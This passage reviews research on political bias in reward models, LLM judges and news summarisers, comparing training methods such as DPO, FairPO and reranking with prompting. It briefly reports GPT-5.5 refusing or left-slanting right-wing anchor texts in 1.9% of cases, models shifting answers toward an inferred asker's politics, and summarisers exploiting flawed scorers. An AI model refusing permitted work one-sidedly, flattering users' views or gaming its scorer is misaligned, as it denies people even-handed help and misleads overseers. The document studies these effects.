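Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models favour one political side. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. All three off-the-shelf reward models they tested gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

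Those models had learned from human preferences, which could be partisan. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of the Pythia model on each of four datasets, which covered common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science, and simple facts written by language models. Left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 resulting models, and larger models usually leaned further left.

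The researchers tested whether political examples in the datasets or writing style alone could explain the lean. Political examples made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after the researchers removed them. To test style, they trained a very simple model that looks only at short sequences of words. This model showed the lean clearly only for the facts written by language models. The cause remains unknown.

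The off-the-shelf reward models' political preference varied by topic. Summing the regression terms gives left-leaning statements a lead of about 1.37 reward points on climate change and 0.60 on the minimum wage, and right-leaning statements a lead of 0.13 on taxation. One weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides. If it made the left-leaning ones more moderate or more carefully argued, a reward model could prefer them for that reason.

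A preference of this kind has a different effect from a constant error in the polarity score. Suppose the scorer measures slant correctly, but a second reward model adds a small bonus for leaning left:

−|t − 0.5| + 0.2(1 − t)

The best score is still at 0.5, because moving left loses more than it gains. But a summary 0.1 to the left of the midpoint loses only 0.08, compared with 0.12 for one equally far to the right. Since real summaries vary, their average will tend to drift slightly left. If the bonus were larger than the polarity weight, the target would not protect against a leftward shift at all.

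In a later study, *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a left-wing bias. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of Fulay and colleagues, because they tested which side's statements scored higher, whereas Elle measured how closely the rewards for all possible answers matched the spread of opinion within a group.

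*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) confirmed a left lean in six chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using three tests. But the models' answers moved to the right when the person asking was described as a conservative Republican, and rightward shifts were eight times as large as leftward ones. Part of the measured lean may therefore reflect who the model assumes is asking. An LLM judge might respond to similar hints in its instructions.

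### Is a left lean a fault?

Many researchers treat the political lean as a defect to remove. Their best argument is that models treat comparable groups unequally, which doesn't depend on the political middle being correct. For example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity more freely than Islam, and accuracy does not explain the difference. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* adds that people often see language models as neutral authorities. It cites an experiment with 935 voters in which short conversations with a model reduced stated support for Trump among about 20% of his supporters. A slanted summariser could have a similar influence without its readers noticing any attempt to persuade them.

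Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that this view misunderstands what developers are trying to do. Developers usually want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff's argument runs as follows:

1. Training a model to be harmless means choosing what counts as harm. In practice, developers emphasise fairness, inclusion and the avoidance of hate speech, which are central to left-wing morality. Conservatives tend to care about these too, but also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out.
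2. Training a model to be honest means following the best evidence. On climate change and vaccines, the people who reject that evidence are more often on the far right.
3. A model that met both aims would therefore lean left, and correcting the lean would make it less harmless or less honest.

The second step is the strongest. If one party's politicians make more false claims about a subject, a scorer that rewards accuracy will give the other party higher scores on that subject, and requiring equal scores would create false balance.

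But the argument doesn't show that the lean is inevitable. Its first step describes a choice developers have made, since Hagendorff acknowledges that a right-wing version of alignment could emphasise community, authority and sacredness. Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that honesty leads to left-leaning views, but their truthfulness models still leaned left after training on data without political examples, and favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. Respect for climate science can't explain that pattern. The models also favoured the left on labour unions, and whether unions are good is largely a dispute over values.

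Hagendorff's claim that the lean comes mainly from post-training is also doubtful. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that models without post-training also made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was generally milder. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which used US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between models' leanings and their post-training data. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models started further right and moved left after fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed, but post-training is unlikely to be the whole cause.

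The dispute matters less for summaries than for a chatbot's own opinions. A summariser can accurately report a conservative argument about union power without endorsing it, and neither honesty nor harmlessness requires it to give that argument less space. Hagendorff's case applies when a source makes a factual claim that the evidence contradicts. That is a reason to check such claims separately, but not to accept a scorer that prefers one side on questions of value.

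### Skewed anchors

An LLM judge can have a well-designed scale and still put the centre in the wrong place. Political Consistency Training gives its highest reward halfway between the left-wing and right-wing anchor responses. If the anchors' true slants are 0.1 and 0.9, that midpoint is roughly 0.5. But if the model writing the right-wing anchor softens it to 0.6, the midpoint moves to about 0.35. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with this reward would learn to treat the skewed midpoint as balanced.

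Four models were audited as possible sources of anchors. An LLM judge checked whether each anchor leaned as instructed and rated how easily it could tell apart the two anchors in each pair.

| Model writing the anchors | Usable pairs | Pairs with little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 55.4% |

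GPT-5.5 also refused to write the right-wing anchor or slanted it to the left in 1.9% of cases, mostly on race and identity. It never did this with the left-wing anchor. Phan and colleagues chose Gemini, although Claude and Grok did slightly better than it.

The audit rules out anchors that are nearly identical or lean the wrong way, but it does not test whether the two anchors are equally far from the centre. Anchors at 0.3 and 0.95 would look clearly different and lean in the right directions, but their midpoint would be 0.625. Asking readers from both parties to rate how strongly each anchor leans would test this more directly. Phan and colleagues have not tested anchors written and labelled by people.

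The trained model ranked first with all four evaluation judges. This gives some further reassurance, because the judges compared answers about opposing subjects without using the anchors, and a badly skewed midpoint should have shown up as unequal treatment. Below first place, the order depended on the judge, so small differences between models may not hold with a different one, even if a large improvement can. Among the six commercial models that all four judges scored, GPT-5.5 ranked third for sentiment consistency when it was the judge itself and last when Gemini was the judge.

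### Reducing a scorer's bias

The obvious remedy for biased labels is to recruit raters from several political sides. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried something similar with general preference data. They drew a panel of 145 raters at random, subject to quotas based on the US population, and trained Llama models on that panel's preferences alone. These models followed a set of principles from a representative American panel better than models trained on all the raters' preferences. A second version, which kept everyone's data but gave more weight to people the random draw was more likely to select, brought a smaller improvement.

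The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, but not political party. A panel could meet all seven and still contain too many Democrats. The panel for a political scorer would need a party quota too, and researchers should keep each side's ratings separate. If Democrats place a summary at 0.7 and Republicans place it at 0.3, the average is a neutral 0.5, although each side thinks the summary favours the other.

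Researchers can check the classifier for a constant error before training starts by scoring pairs of texts that lean equally far in opposite directions. The true scores of each pair add up to 1, so a classifier with a constant error b gives scores that add up to 1 + 2b. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.85 add up to 1.10, so b is 0.05. Researchers could then subtract b from every score, ideally using a separate estimate for each topic.

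The difficulty is finding texts that are equally far from the centre. Khetan and Khetan's judges also scored a clearly left-leaning response and a clearly right-leaning one. On the scale used here, the scores were about 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.06 and imply an error of +0.03. The balanced response implied an error of −0.08. The judges therefore seem to err towards the right when tested with the pair and towards the left when tested with the balanced response. The right-leaning response may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one. Three texts are far too few to decide, and a useful test would need many pairs that readers from both parties consider equally strong.

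Changing only the names in a text avoids part of this problem, because the rest stays the same. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, hid the countries' identities from its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which had only a minor effect on the scores. A political scorer could be tested the same way, by hiding the names of politicians and parties. This would catch a penalty like the one for naming the senator, but not a bias towards a side's arguments or vocabulary.

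*Poli-Bias* also rescored every answer with a second judge from a different developer and reached the same main conclusions. Using several judges reduces errors specific to one judge, but not errors they share. Khetan and Khetan deliberately chose three judges whose own answers differed politically, with Grok the furthest right, yet all three gave the balanced response similar scores. If that response really was balanced, averaging the scores would have left almost all of the error. Telling a scorer to adopt another group's viewpoint may not help either. Elle tried three ways of doing this with reward models, and none reliably brought the models closer to the intended group.

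Publishing separate error rates for left-leaning and right-leaning texts takes less work than the other remedies and would make them easier to judge. Ceron and colleagues' classifier had an overall F1 of 0.73 on news articles, which doesn't show that it missed far more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. Lei and colleagues gave only an overall F1 for the classifier behind PoCa, which isn't enough to tell which way its mistakes would push a summary. The most useful rates would be broken down by topic and measured on summaries rather than articles, using outlets that the classifier had not seen in training. They should also include how often the classifier labels a left-leaning summary as right-leaning and the reverse.

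## Steering summaries without reinforcement learning

Researchers can also reduce slant without a reward. They can change what the summariser learns to imitate, adjust its drafts as it writes, train it on pairs of better and worse summaries, or have it write several summaries and keep the best.

### Writing a neutral headline first

Lee and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to turn BART into their headline-first summariser. It works as follows:

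- The input is one long text containing the headlines and articles from the left, centre and right outlets, with a label in front of each part. The order of the outlets is random, so position gives nothing away.
- The output is a headline followed by a summary. In training, both come from the AllSides experts.
- The loss is the same −log p penalty that trained PoCa's base summariser, summed over the words of the headline and the summary.

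BART generates one token at a time, so every word of the summary depends on the headline before it. The table gives scores on the arousal metric, which adds up emotionally charged words that the experts didn't use. It also includes Bang and colleagues' polarity minimisation method, explained below.

| Text | Arousal score (lower is calmer) |
|---|---|
| Source articles | 10.40 |
| BART trained on other multi-article news summaries | 8.61 |
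| BART trained on the AllSides summaries | 2.85 |
| The same, writing a headline first | 2.53 |
| BART with polarity minimisation | 1.78 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the experts. The headline added a little more, but it seems to have made the summaries less accurate. On a test that compares answers to the same questions based on the summary and on its sources, the score fell from 58.50% without headlines to 45.95% with them.

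One story, about House Democrats requesting documents from 81 people and organisations linked to Donald Trump, shows both effects. Without headlines, the model copied a right-leaning article's claim that the Russia investigation was "a waste of time and taxpayer money". The headline-first model's summary reported the request in a calm tone but attributed it to the House Intelligence Committee instead of the Judiciary Committee. Lee and colleagues also found that a mistake in the headline tended to make the summary after it worse.

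### Translating between left and right

Bang and colleagues gave BART a second task during training. It reads a left-leaning article and learns to write the right-leaning article about the same event, and also does the reverse. The total loss is

L = L_summary + λ L_polar

where L_summary is the usual penalty for departing from the expert's summary. L_polar is the same kind of penalty for departing from the opposing article, and λ sets its weight. The method needs articles labelled left and right, but no classifier.

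Bang and colleagues argue that learning to write slanted articles makes summaries more neutral because the model has to concentrate on what the two articles share. From an article about the union's hopes for the minimum wage, a model could predict that the opposing article will mention the vote and the new wage, but little else. The results partly support this explanation. Training in only one direction gave arousal scores of 2.33 (left to right) and 2.47 (right to left), barely better than the headline-first model, while training in both gave 1.78.

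The choice of article pairs also mattered. The best version used the pairs with the most words found in only one of the two articles, so the articles probably differed in content as well as tone. Pairs chosen because one article used more positive words than the other gave a score of 2.48. A λ of 0.7 to 1 usually worked best, and at 1.5 most versions became more biased.

People judged the best version less biased than the headline-first model in 53% of cases and equally biased in 23%. Its summaries stayed close in meaning to the experts' summaries, with the similarity score falling only from 70.50% to 70.19%. Their overlap in word sequences, measured by BLEU, fell more, from 12.05 to 9.31. Some of the fall in arousal could come from shorter summaries, because the metric doesn't adjust for length.

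Calm wording can also hide a slanted choice of facts. In 2020, officers used tear gas on protesters before President Trump visited a church near the White House. The left and centre headlines both opened with the tear gas, while the right-leaning one said that Trump "Pays Homage To Church Burned In Riots". The best model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests", which replaces "riots" with "protests" but omits the tear gas. The experts' headline covered the tear gas as the "Dispersal of Protesters". Omitting it would improve the model's score on the arousal metric.

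*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* gives a large language model a graph of how events in different articles relate to one another, to show where the bias lies.

### NeutraSum's two neutrality losses

*Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes NeutraSum, another summariser based on BART. Its training pairs each NeuS triplet with two left-leaning and two right-leaning articles from the collection that Baly and colleagues released. Two extra losses compare the encodings of these texts.

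Let z be the encoding that NeutraSum tries to make neutral, and let sim be a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The equal-distance loss is

L_ED = |sim(z, left) − sim(z, right)|

If z has a similarity of 0.7 to the left-leaning articles and 0.5 to the right-leaning ones, the loss is 0.2. It falls to zero when the two similarities match, even if both are low. The contrastive loss therefore also pulls z towards the expert's summary and away from the partisan articles:

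L_con = −log [e^(sim(z, expert)/τ) / (e^(sim(z, expert)/τ) + e^(sim(z, left)/τ) + e^(sim(z, right)/τ))]

where τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The total loss gives these two and the usual summary loss a third of the weight each.

Both losses can affect a summary's slant only indirectly, because neither is calculated from the finished text. In the paper's equations, they use z, which the model computes from the three input articles before it writes anything. The partisan articles also cover many topics, so z may be closer to one side just because that side's articles share a subject with the triplet.

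Liu, Luo and colleagues had a Llama model pick out the words in each summary that express an attitude, then looked up the emotional ratings of those words. NeutraSum's arousal score was 1.72, slightly better than the headline-first model's 1.81, while the experts scored 1.48. Removing the equal-distance loss raised NeutraSum's score slightly, to 1.77, and removing the contrastive loss raised it to 1.74. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above because they are based on different words.

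### Testing a summariser with a political compass

Liu, Luo and colleagues also gave their models the Political Compass Test. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes it as 62 multiple-choice questions. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each centred on zero.

NeutraSum scored −0.38 on the economic axis, the same as the headline-first model. Without one of its neutrality losses, it scored 0.38 or 0.42, depending on which loss was removed. A score of 0.38 is as far from zero as −0.38, although the paper treats the change as a drift away from neutrality.

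Scores on the social axis give more reason to doubt the test. With equal weights on the three losses, NeutraSum scored 2.41 (moderately authoritarian). With weights of 0.7 for the summary loss, 0.2 for equal distance and 0.1 for contrast, it scored −4.0 (clearly libertarian). Yet the share of the experts' words that its summaries recovered hardly changed (52.9% and 53.3%). If a change in training can reverse a model's apparent politics while its summaries still match the experts' about as well, the test probably doesn't measure anything that matters for the summaries.

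The test asks a summariser for its own opinions, but a summariser's job is to report other people's. A model could lean left on all 62 questions and still summarise the minimum-wage vote fairly, or score zero and still leave out the restaurant association. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), which Liu, Luo and colleagues cite for the test, lists other criticisms, including vague statements, unclear scoring, a libertarian bias and a focus on Western debates. Liu, Luo and colleagues call the test auxiliary and accept that it doesn't measure the bias of any particular summary.

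### Guiding the summary while the model writes it

*P3SUM* uses a bias classifier while generating a summary and aims to match the source's political stance, so a left-leaning article should get a left-leaning summary. Liu and colleagues chose a diffusion language model, which starts with random noise and refines the whole text at once instead of writing one token after another. The classifier can therefore assess a complete draft at every step.

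The model first learns to summarise from ordinary examples. To summarise a new article, it works as follows:

1. Take the article's stance (left, centre or right) as the target.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random score at every position in the summary.
3. Predict a full draft from these noisy scores.
4. Have the classifier read the draft, then change the scores in the direction that makes the target stance more probable.
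5. Turn the scores into nearly definite word choices, add a smaller amount of noise and return to step 3.

If S stands for the scores, step 4 is

S_new = S + λ ∇ f(target | softmax(S))

where f is the classifier's output for the target stance and λ sets the strength of the steering. The policy gradient was necessary for PoCa because its reward models see only the chosen words, which change abruptly. *P3SUM* avoids that problem by letting the classifier read a blend of possible words, which can change gradually. This requires the classifier and the summariser to divide text into the same tokens.

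The table shows how often the summary had the same stance label as the article.

| Summariser | POLITICS | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P3SUM* | 54.4% | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| *P3SUM* without the classifier | 33.7% | 39.5% | 52.4% |
| Best of the other systems tested | 53.5% | 48.7% | 53.2% |

The classifier made a large difference on two of the three news collections. But *P3SUM* was clearly ahead of the other systems only on CNN/Daily Mail, and those systems, such as T5 and Llama 2, are now old. The same classifier both steered and judged the summaries, which should have favoured *P3SUM*, yet almost half of its summaries still had the wrong label.

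The classifier labelled 57% of the human-written summaries in CNN/Daily Mail as changing the stance of their articles. The writers may really have shifted the slant that often, but the classifier may also be unreliable on short texts.

Liu and colleagues had people check summaries of 150 articles. The summaries kept the article's stance in 59% of cases but were faithful to its facts in only 49%. One summary of a left-leaning editorial about tax cuts stated that Barack Obama "has earned less than $250,000", and the classifier labelled it right-leaning. Stronger steering does not solve this, because the text breaks down when λ is too high.

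### Learning from pairs of summaries

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a summariser on pairs of summaries of the same articles, one better (y_w) and one worse (y_l). A person, classifier or LLM judge has to decide which summary is better, but training needs no separate reward model.

DPO builds on the earlier formula for the best summariser under a KL penalty of strength β. Solving it for the reward gives

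r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] + constant

The constant is the same for every summary of the same articles, so it cancels when DPO compares two of them. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies DPO to political summaries, gives the loss as

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

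where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At the start of training, both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better summary while halving that of the worse one. The difference in reward becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. As the difference grows, the loss flattens out, so training concentrates on pairs that the model does not yet tell apart.

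### FairPO

Li and colleagues used a form of DPO in FairPO, which tries to make summaries cover each side's documents equally well. They create the pairs by changing the input:

1. The model summarises the full set of documents, and a scorer finds which side the summary covers most and which it covers least.
2. The model writes a second summary after the removal of some documents from the best-covered side. The number removed equals 10% of the set.
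3. It writes a third after a similar removal from the least-covered side.
4. The fairest of the three summaries becomes the better one in the pair, and the least fair becomes the worse one.

The scorer uses equal coverage (EC), the fairness measure from Li and colleagues' earlier work. A document's coverage is the average probability that it supports each sentence of the summary. Let c be a document's coverage minus the average coverage of all documents in the set. For one summary and K sides,

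EC = (1/K) Σ |average c for side k|

Coverage parity (CP) uses the same formula but averages c over all the document sets in the test before taking the absolute value. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

Suppose a summary covers three left-leaning articles with a probability of 0.6 each and one right-leaning article with 0.2. The average is 0.5, so c is 0.1 for the left and −0.3 for the right, and EC is 0.2. A summary of another four articles might have the opposite imbalance, with 0.4 for each left-leaning article and 0.8 for the right-leaning one. Its EC is also 0.2, but CP, which detects only a consistent lean, is 0 because the errors cancel across the two summaries.

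FairPO uses both measures. It uses EC to select the pairs, and during training it gives more weight to better summaries that cover a side the model has underrepresented.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1, averaged over one set of product reviews and two of tweets. Li and colleagues split their data into training and test sets in three ways, so the table shows the first split and the average of all three.

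| Method | EC, first split | CP, first split | EC, three splits | CP, three splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training | 5.09 | 1.17 | 5.14 | 1.30 |
| Policy gradient | 5.04 | 1.24 | 5.07 | 1.27 |
| DPO | 4.49 | 0.75 | 4.72 | 0.94 |
| FairPO | 4.39 | 0.39 | 4.53 | 0.50 |

FairPO's clearest advantage over DPO is in CP. Much of this advantage seems to come from the changing weights, since FairPO's CP on the first split was 0.64 without them and 0.39 with them. People who compared 30 pairs of review summaries judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and DPO's fairer in 9.

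Only one of the three collections, a set of political tweets, has documents labelled left, centre or right. On that set, FairPO and DPO had almost the same EC (4.24 and 4.25, compared with 4.50 before training) and similar CP scores (0.42 and 0.47). With Mistral, another model, DPO did slightly better than FairPO on both measures, so the evidence that FairPO's additions help with political text is weak.

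The policy-gradient row is Li and colleagues' re-run of PoCa's method without its supervised loss, which they left out because they lacked human-written summaries. It hardly changed Llama. Training on Mistral and Gemma 2 was very unstable even after they cut the learning rate to a thousandth of its original value, so they gave up on those models. These results are a reason for caution about policy gradient, but they are not a full test of PoCa. Besides omitting the supervised loss, Li and colleagues trained offline on a fixed collection of summaries, whereas PoCa samples new ones as it learns. The small effect on Llama is also not surprising, because they took its learning rate from the PoCa paper, and it was a fiftieth of the one they used for DPO.

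### Writing several summaries and keeping the best

Reranking leaves the summariser unchanged. The model writes several summaries of the same articles, a scorer rates each one, and the reader sees only the best. For the four minimum-wage articles, a reranker with the proportional target would keep the summary whose polarity score was closest to 0.35.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tested reranking on one-sentence summaries of either the left's or the right's view of a subject. Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries for each input. A Qwen model scored them for coverage, the share of that side's key points that the summary includes, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's points that come from that side. Ri and colleagues also tried DPO, using Qwen's scores to sort Llama's summaries into better and worse ones. Political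 science students then checked the results against the articles.

| Method | Key points included | Key points missed | Unsupported points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, no selection | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| DPO on reranked summaries | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Reranking helped, and training on its choices with DPO helped more. Coverage was 0.410 for reranking and 0.437 for DPO, while faithfulness was 0.673 for reranking and 0.724 for DPO. However, the study measured how well a summary represents one side, not whether it balances the sides.

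Before using any scorer, Ri and colleagues tested it on 370 summaries they had built from known key points. Given two summaries of the same article, Qwen picked the one with better coverage 75% of the time, but the more faithful one only 52% of the time, which is about chance. Its faithfulness scores still correlated fairly well (0.62) with the true ones across all the summaries. The 52% matters more for reranking, which only chooses between summaries of the same articles, and may explain why reranking improved faithfulness so little.

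Selection also can't produce a summary that the model never writes. If one summary in five is well balanced, nine attempts will include at least one balanced summary 87% of the time. If only one in a hundred is, the figure drops to 9%.

Huang and colleagues tested a method in which each model in a family summarised the same news articles, and the largest compared the summaries in pairs to choose the fairest. Neither this nor any other remedy they tested solved the problem of preserving the sources' tone towards the main people and organisations in the story.

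### Cost, access and flawed scorers

These studies used different data and measured different things, so their results don't show which method reduces slant most. Their practical requirements are easier to compare.

| Method | Work before use | Extra work per summary | Access needed | What the scorer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised losses | Fine-tuning on expert summaries | None | Summariser's parameters | Nothing |
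| Guided decoding | Training a diffusion model to summarise | 1,000 steps, each with a classifier | Parameters of summariser and classifier | Changes every draft |
| DPO and FairPO | Writing and scoring pairs, then fine-tuning | None | Summariser's parameters | Sorts the pairs |
| Reranking | None | Several summaries and their scores | The summariser's text output | Picks one finished summary |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeated sampling, scoring and updating | None | Summariser's parameters | Scores every sample in training |

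Of these methods, only reranking works with a commercial model whose parameters are secret, and a team can start using it immediately. But writing nine candidates for each summary costs about nine times as much as writing one. For a news app with millions of readers, training would soon be cheaper, unless many readers share the same summary. Ri and colleagues' DPO training took two to three days on four high-end graphics processors.

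Reranking also limits how much harm a flawed scorer can do. Choosing the best of nine summaries can't make any particular summary more than nine times as likely as before. If the summariser writes a nearly empty summary once in a thousand attempts, and the scorer wrongly rates it above everything else, readers would still see it less than 1% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty could make it the usual summary.

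DPO falls between the two. The scorer labels a fixed set of pairs, so training cannot keep exploiting new scorer errors, but the model still learns any error that is consistent across the pairs. Ri and colleagues repeated the cycle of writing, scoring and training, which brings back some of the risk because the scorer is then applied to summaries shaped by the previous round.

Guided decoding steers the model directly towards changes that raise the classifier's score, whether or not they change what readers would see as slant. The classifier's errors are not trained into the summariser, though, and researchers can replace the classifier without retraining the summariser. Supervised losses need no classifier, but the summariser learns the AllSides experts' idea of neutrality, along with any slant in their choice of facts.

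## Prompting compared with training

Prompting changes only the instructions given with the articles, not the model. Like reranking, it works with a commercial model whose parameters are secret. Training is therefore worthwhile only if it achieves something that a well-written prompt cannot.

### Prompting methods

The simplest method is to ask the model to be neutral. Huang and colleagues tried this on sets of left, centre and right news articles. One of their prompts instructs the model to separate facts from opinions, represent different perspectives in a balanced way and favour no political position. A shorter one only describes the model as an unbiased assistant.

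A structured prompt sets out steps for the model to follow. The one in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, a study from August 2026, has the model work through four things before it writes the summary:

1. It identifies the policy or bill under debate.
2. It lists the speakers' main arguments for and against.
3. It plans an opening that names the topic but drops any political framing in the user's request.
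4. It states that it will summarise the policy and the differing views neutrally.

For the minimum-wage vote, the second step would list the union's forecast of higher pay and the restaurant association's forecast of job losses. As with the headline-first summariser, what the model writes first affects the rest, so listing both forecasts should make the summary less likely to omit one. But an error in the list could carry over into the summary.

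Self-review takes three requests. The model first writes a draft. It then audits the draft for loaded language, partisan framing and deference to the user's politics. Finally, it uses the source, the draft and the audit to write a corrected summary. Because the same model does all three steps, its audit may miss slant that it introduced in the draft.

A prompt also sets a target for the summariser, even if its author never names one. Huang and colleagues' structured prompt tells the model to note alternative views that the articles only imply, which would pull the summary of a one-sided set of articles towards the midpoint. Another of their prompts is close to the proportional target. It gives each publisher's name and political leaning, and tells the model to include every viewpoint in proportion and not to invent missing perspectives. If all the minimum-wage articles favoured the rise,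 the first prompt might produce a sentence about employers' objections, but the second should not. Switching targets means editing a few sentences of the prompt, whereas a trained summariser would need retraining.

### Effects on news summaries

Huang and colleagues compared four such prompts with a basic request for a comprehensive summary, using the mid-sized model from each of three families. The structured prompt gave the most consistent results. The others helped some models on some measures and made other results worse.

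When a prompt asked for fairness, summaries from all three families mentioned slightly fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. The models also still struggled to preserve the articles' tone towards them. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model encodes this tone too deeply for instructions about style to change it, but they did not test that explanation.

The prompt that gave the model the publishers' leanings raised the share of neutral sentences most, but it also produced the summaries furthest from the articles' content. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Rouge-1 measured against the articles was 37.5 with the basic prompt, 36.8 with the structured prompt and 33.7 with the publishers' leanings.

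### Summaries of 100 congressional videos

Huang and colleagues did not train any models, but the August 2026 study tested both prompting and training on the same models and material, which makes it the most direct comparison here. Its researchers transcribed 100 videos of US Congress proceedings, averaging just under eight minutes each, and had five small open models summarise each transcript in about 100 words. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then scored the summaries for political neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

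Some requests had no political slant. Others asked for a liberal or a conservative summary, using phrases such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values". The researchers tried to counter the slanted requests either by adding the structured prompt or by training the model with DPO. The DPO models received the slanted requests without the structured prompt.

| Model | Neutral request | Slanted request | Slanted, with structured prompt | Slanted, after DPO |
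|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.66 | 1.20 | 4.57 | 4.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.60 | 1.66 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.85 | 1.56 | 3.20 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.47 | 1.70 | 4.86 | 3.08 |
| Average | 4.24 | 1.72 | 4.16 | 3.98 |

(The averages come from the scores in the table. The paper's text gives 2.14 for the slanted request, which does not match them.)

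The structured prompt and DPO both restored most of the lost neutrality. The structured prompt has the higher average only because of Qwen3.5-9B. Without that model, DPO would average 4.21 and the structured prompt 3.98. DPO did better on Phi-4-mini and Ministral, the two models that were least neutral when not asked for slant. Training may help most with models that are less neutral to begin with, but five models are too few to tell.

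The slanted requests also made the summaries less accurate and less complete. Llama 3 8B's score for sticking to the facts in the transcript fell from 4.87 to about 1.9, and its score for covering the main topics fell from 4.01 to about 2.1. Using a larger model did little to prevent slant. Llama 3.1 70B scored 4.40 for neutrality with a neutral request, but 1.30 when asked for a liberal summary and 2.00 when asked for a conservative one.

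The study tests how well a summariser resists requests for slant. It does not show whether either method improves an ordinary summary, because the researchers did not test the structured prompt or the DPO models with a neutral request. Phi-4-mini's scores hint at an improvement, since after DPO it scored higher with a slanted request than it had originally scored with a neutral one.

The scores also have not been checked against human ratings, and the researchers leave a survey of experts for future work. A structured prompt tells the model to describe a debate and its differing perspectives, and an LLM judge may reward that style even if the summary treats the arguments unfairly. The DPO scores may also be too high if the training pairs came from the same 100 videos. The paper does not report whether they did, or how many pairs the models trained on.

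### Self-review and fairness prompts

The congressional study did not test self-review on these requests, but Ri and colleagues tested it alongside reranking and DPO on their one-sentence summaries of each side's view. Self-review raised the average number of key points per summary from 1.34 to only 1.41, compared with 1.72 for DPO. Unsupported points rose slightly with self-review and fell with DPO.

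Ri and colleagues also tried a debate, in which several copies of the model revise their summaries after reading one another's. With the standard three copies and three rounds, the summaries contained 1.37 key points on average, hardly more than with a single request.

Increasing self-review to as many as 18 rounds raised automatic scores for coverage but not for faithfulness, and DPO still scored higher on both. A debate among nine copies of the model over at least four rounds scored slightly higher on coverage than a DPO model trained with three candidate summaries per input. However, the debate requires at least 36 responses for every sentence a reader sees, and a DPO model trained with 18 candidates per input scored higher than the debate.

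These results concern how fully a summary represents one side, whereas Li and colleagues measured balance between sides when they tested FairPO. For their baseline, they used a prompting method from *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, in which the model is told to follow the mix of views in the documents.

On the first split, the prompt lowered Llama 3.1's EC (unevenness within a summary) from 5.09 to 4.86 and its CP (a consistent lean across summaries) from 1.17 to 0.83. FairPO reduced them more, to 4.39 and 0.39. Averaged over all three splits, the prompt was about as good as ordinary DPO at preventing a consistent lean (a CP of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for DPO) but slightly worse on individual summaries (an EC of 4.80, compared with 4.72). The prompt also did better than the adapted version of PoCa's policy gradient.

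The prompt worked less well on the political tweets. It helped Llama a little, lowering its EC from 4.50 to 4.36, but raised Gemma 2's from 4.20 to 4.33.

The prompt's main drawback was that it lowered summary quality. An LLM judge compared summaries written with and without it, and Li and colleagues subtracted the percentage of losses from the percentage of wins. For factual accuracy, the result was −24 for Llama, −6 for Mistral and −51 for Gemma 2. FairPO's results were all slightly positive. Part of the damage may be specific to this prompt or to the 50-word limit, but the results are a reason to check a fairness prompt's effect on quality as well as its fairness score.

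Such a prompt also requires someone to know which groups matter, and Li and colleagues object that users may not know in advance what kind of unfairness to look for. A news app could automatically include its outlets' political ratings, but ratings would be harder to supply for tweets or readers' comments.

### Comparisons with GPT-4 and Claude

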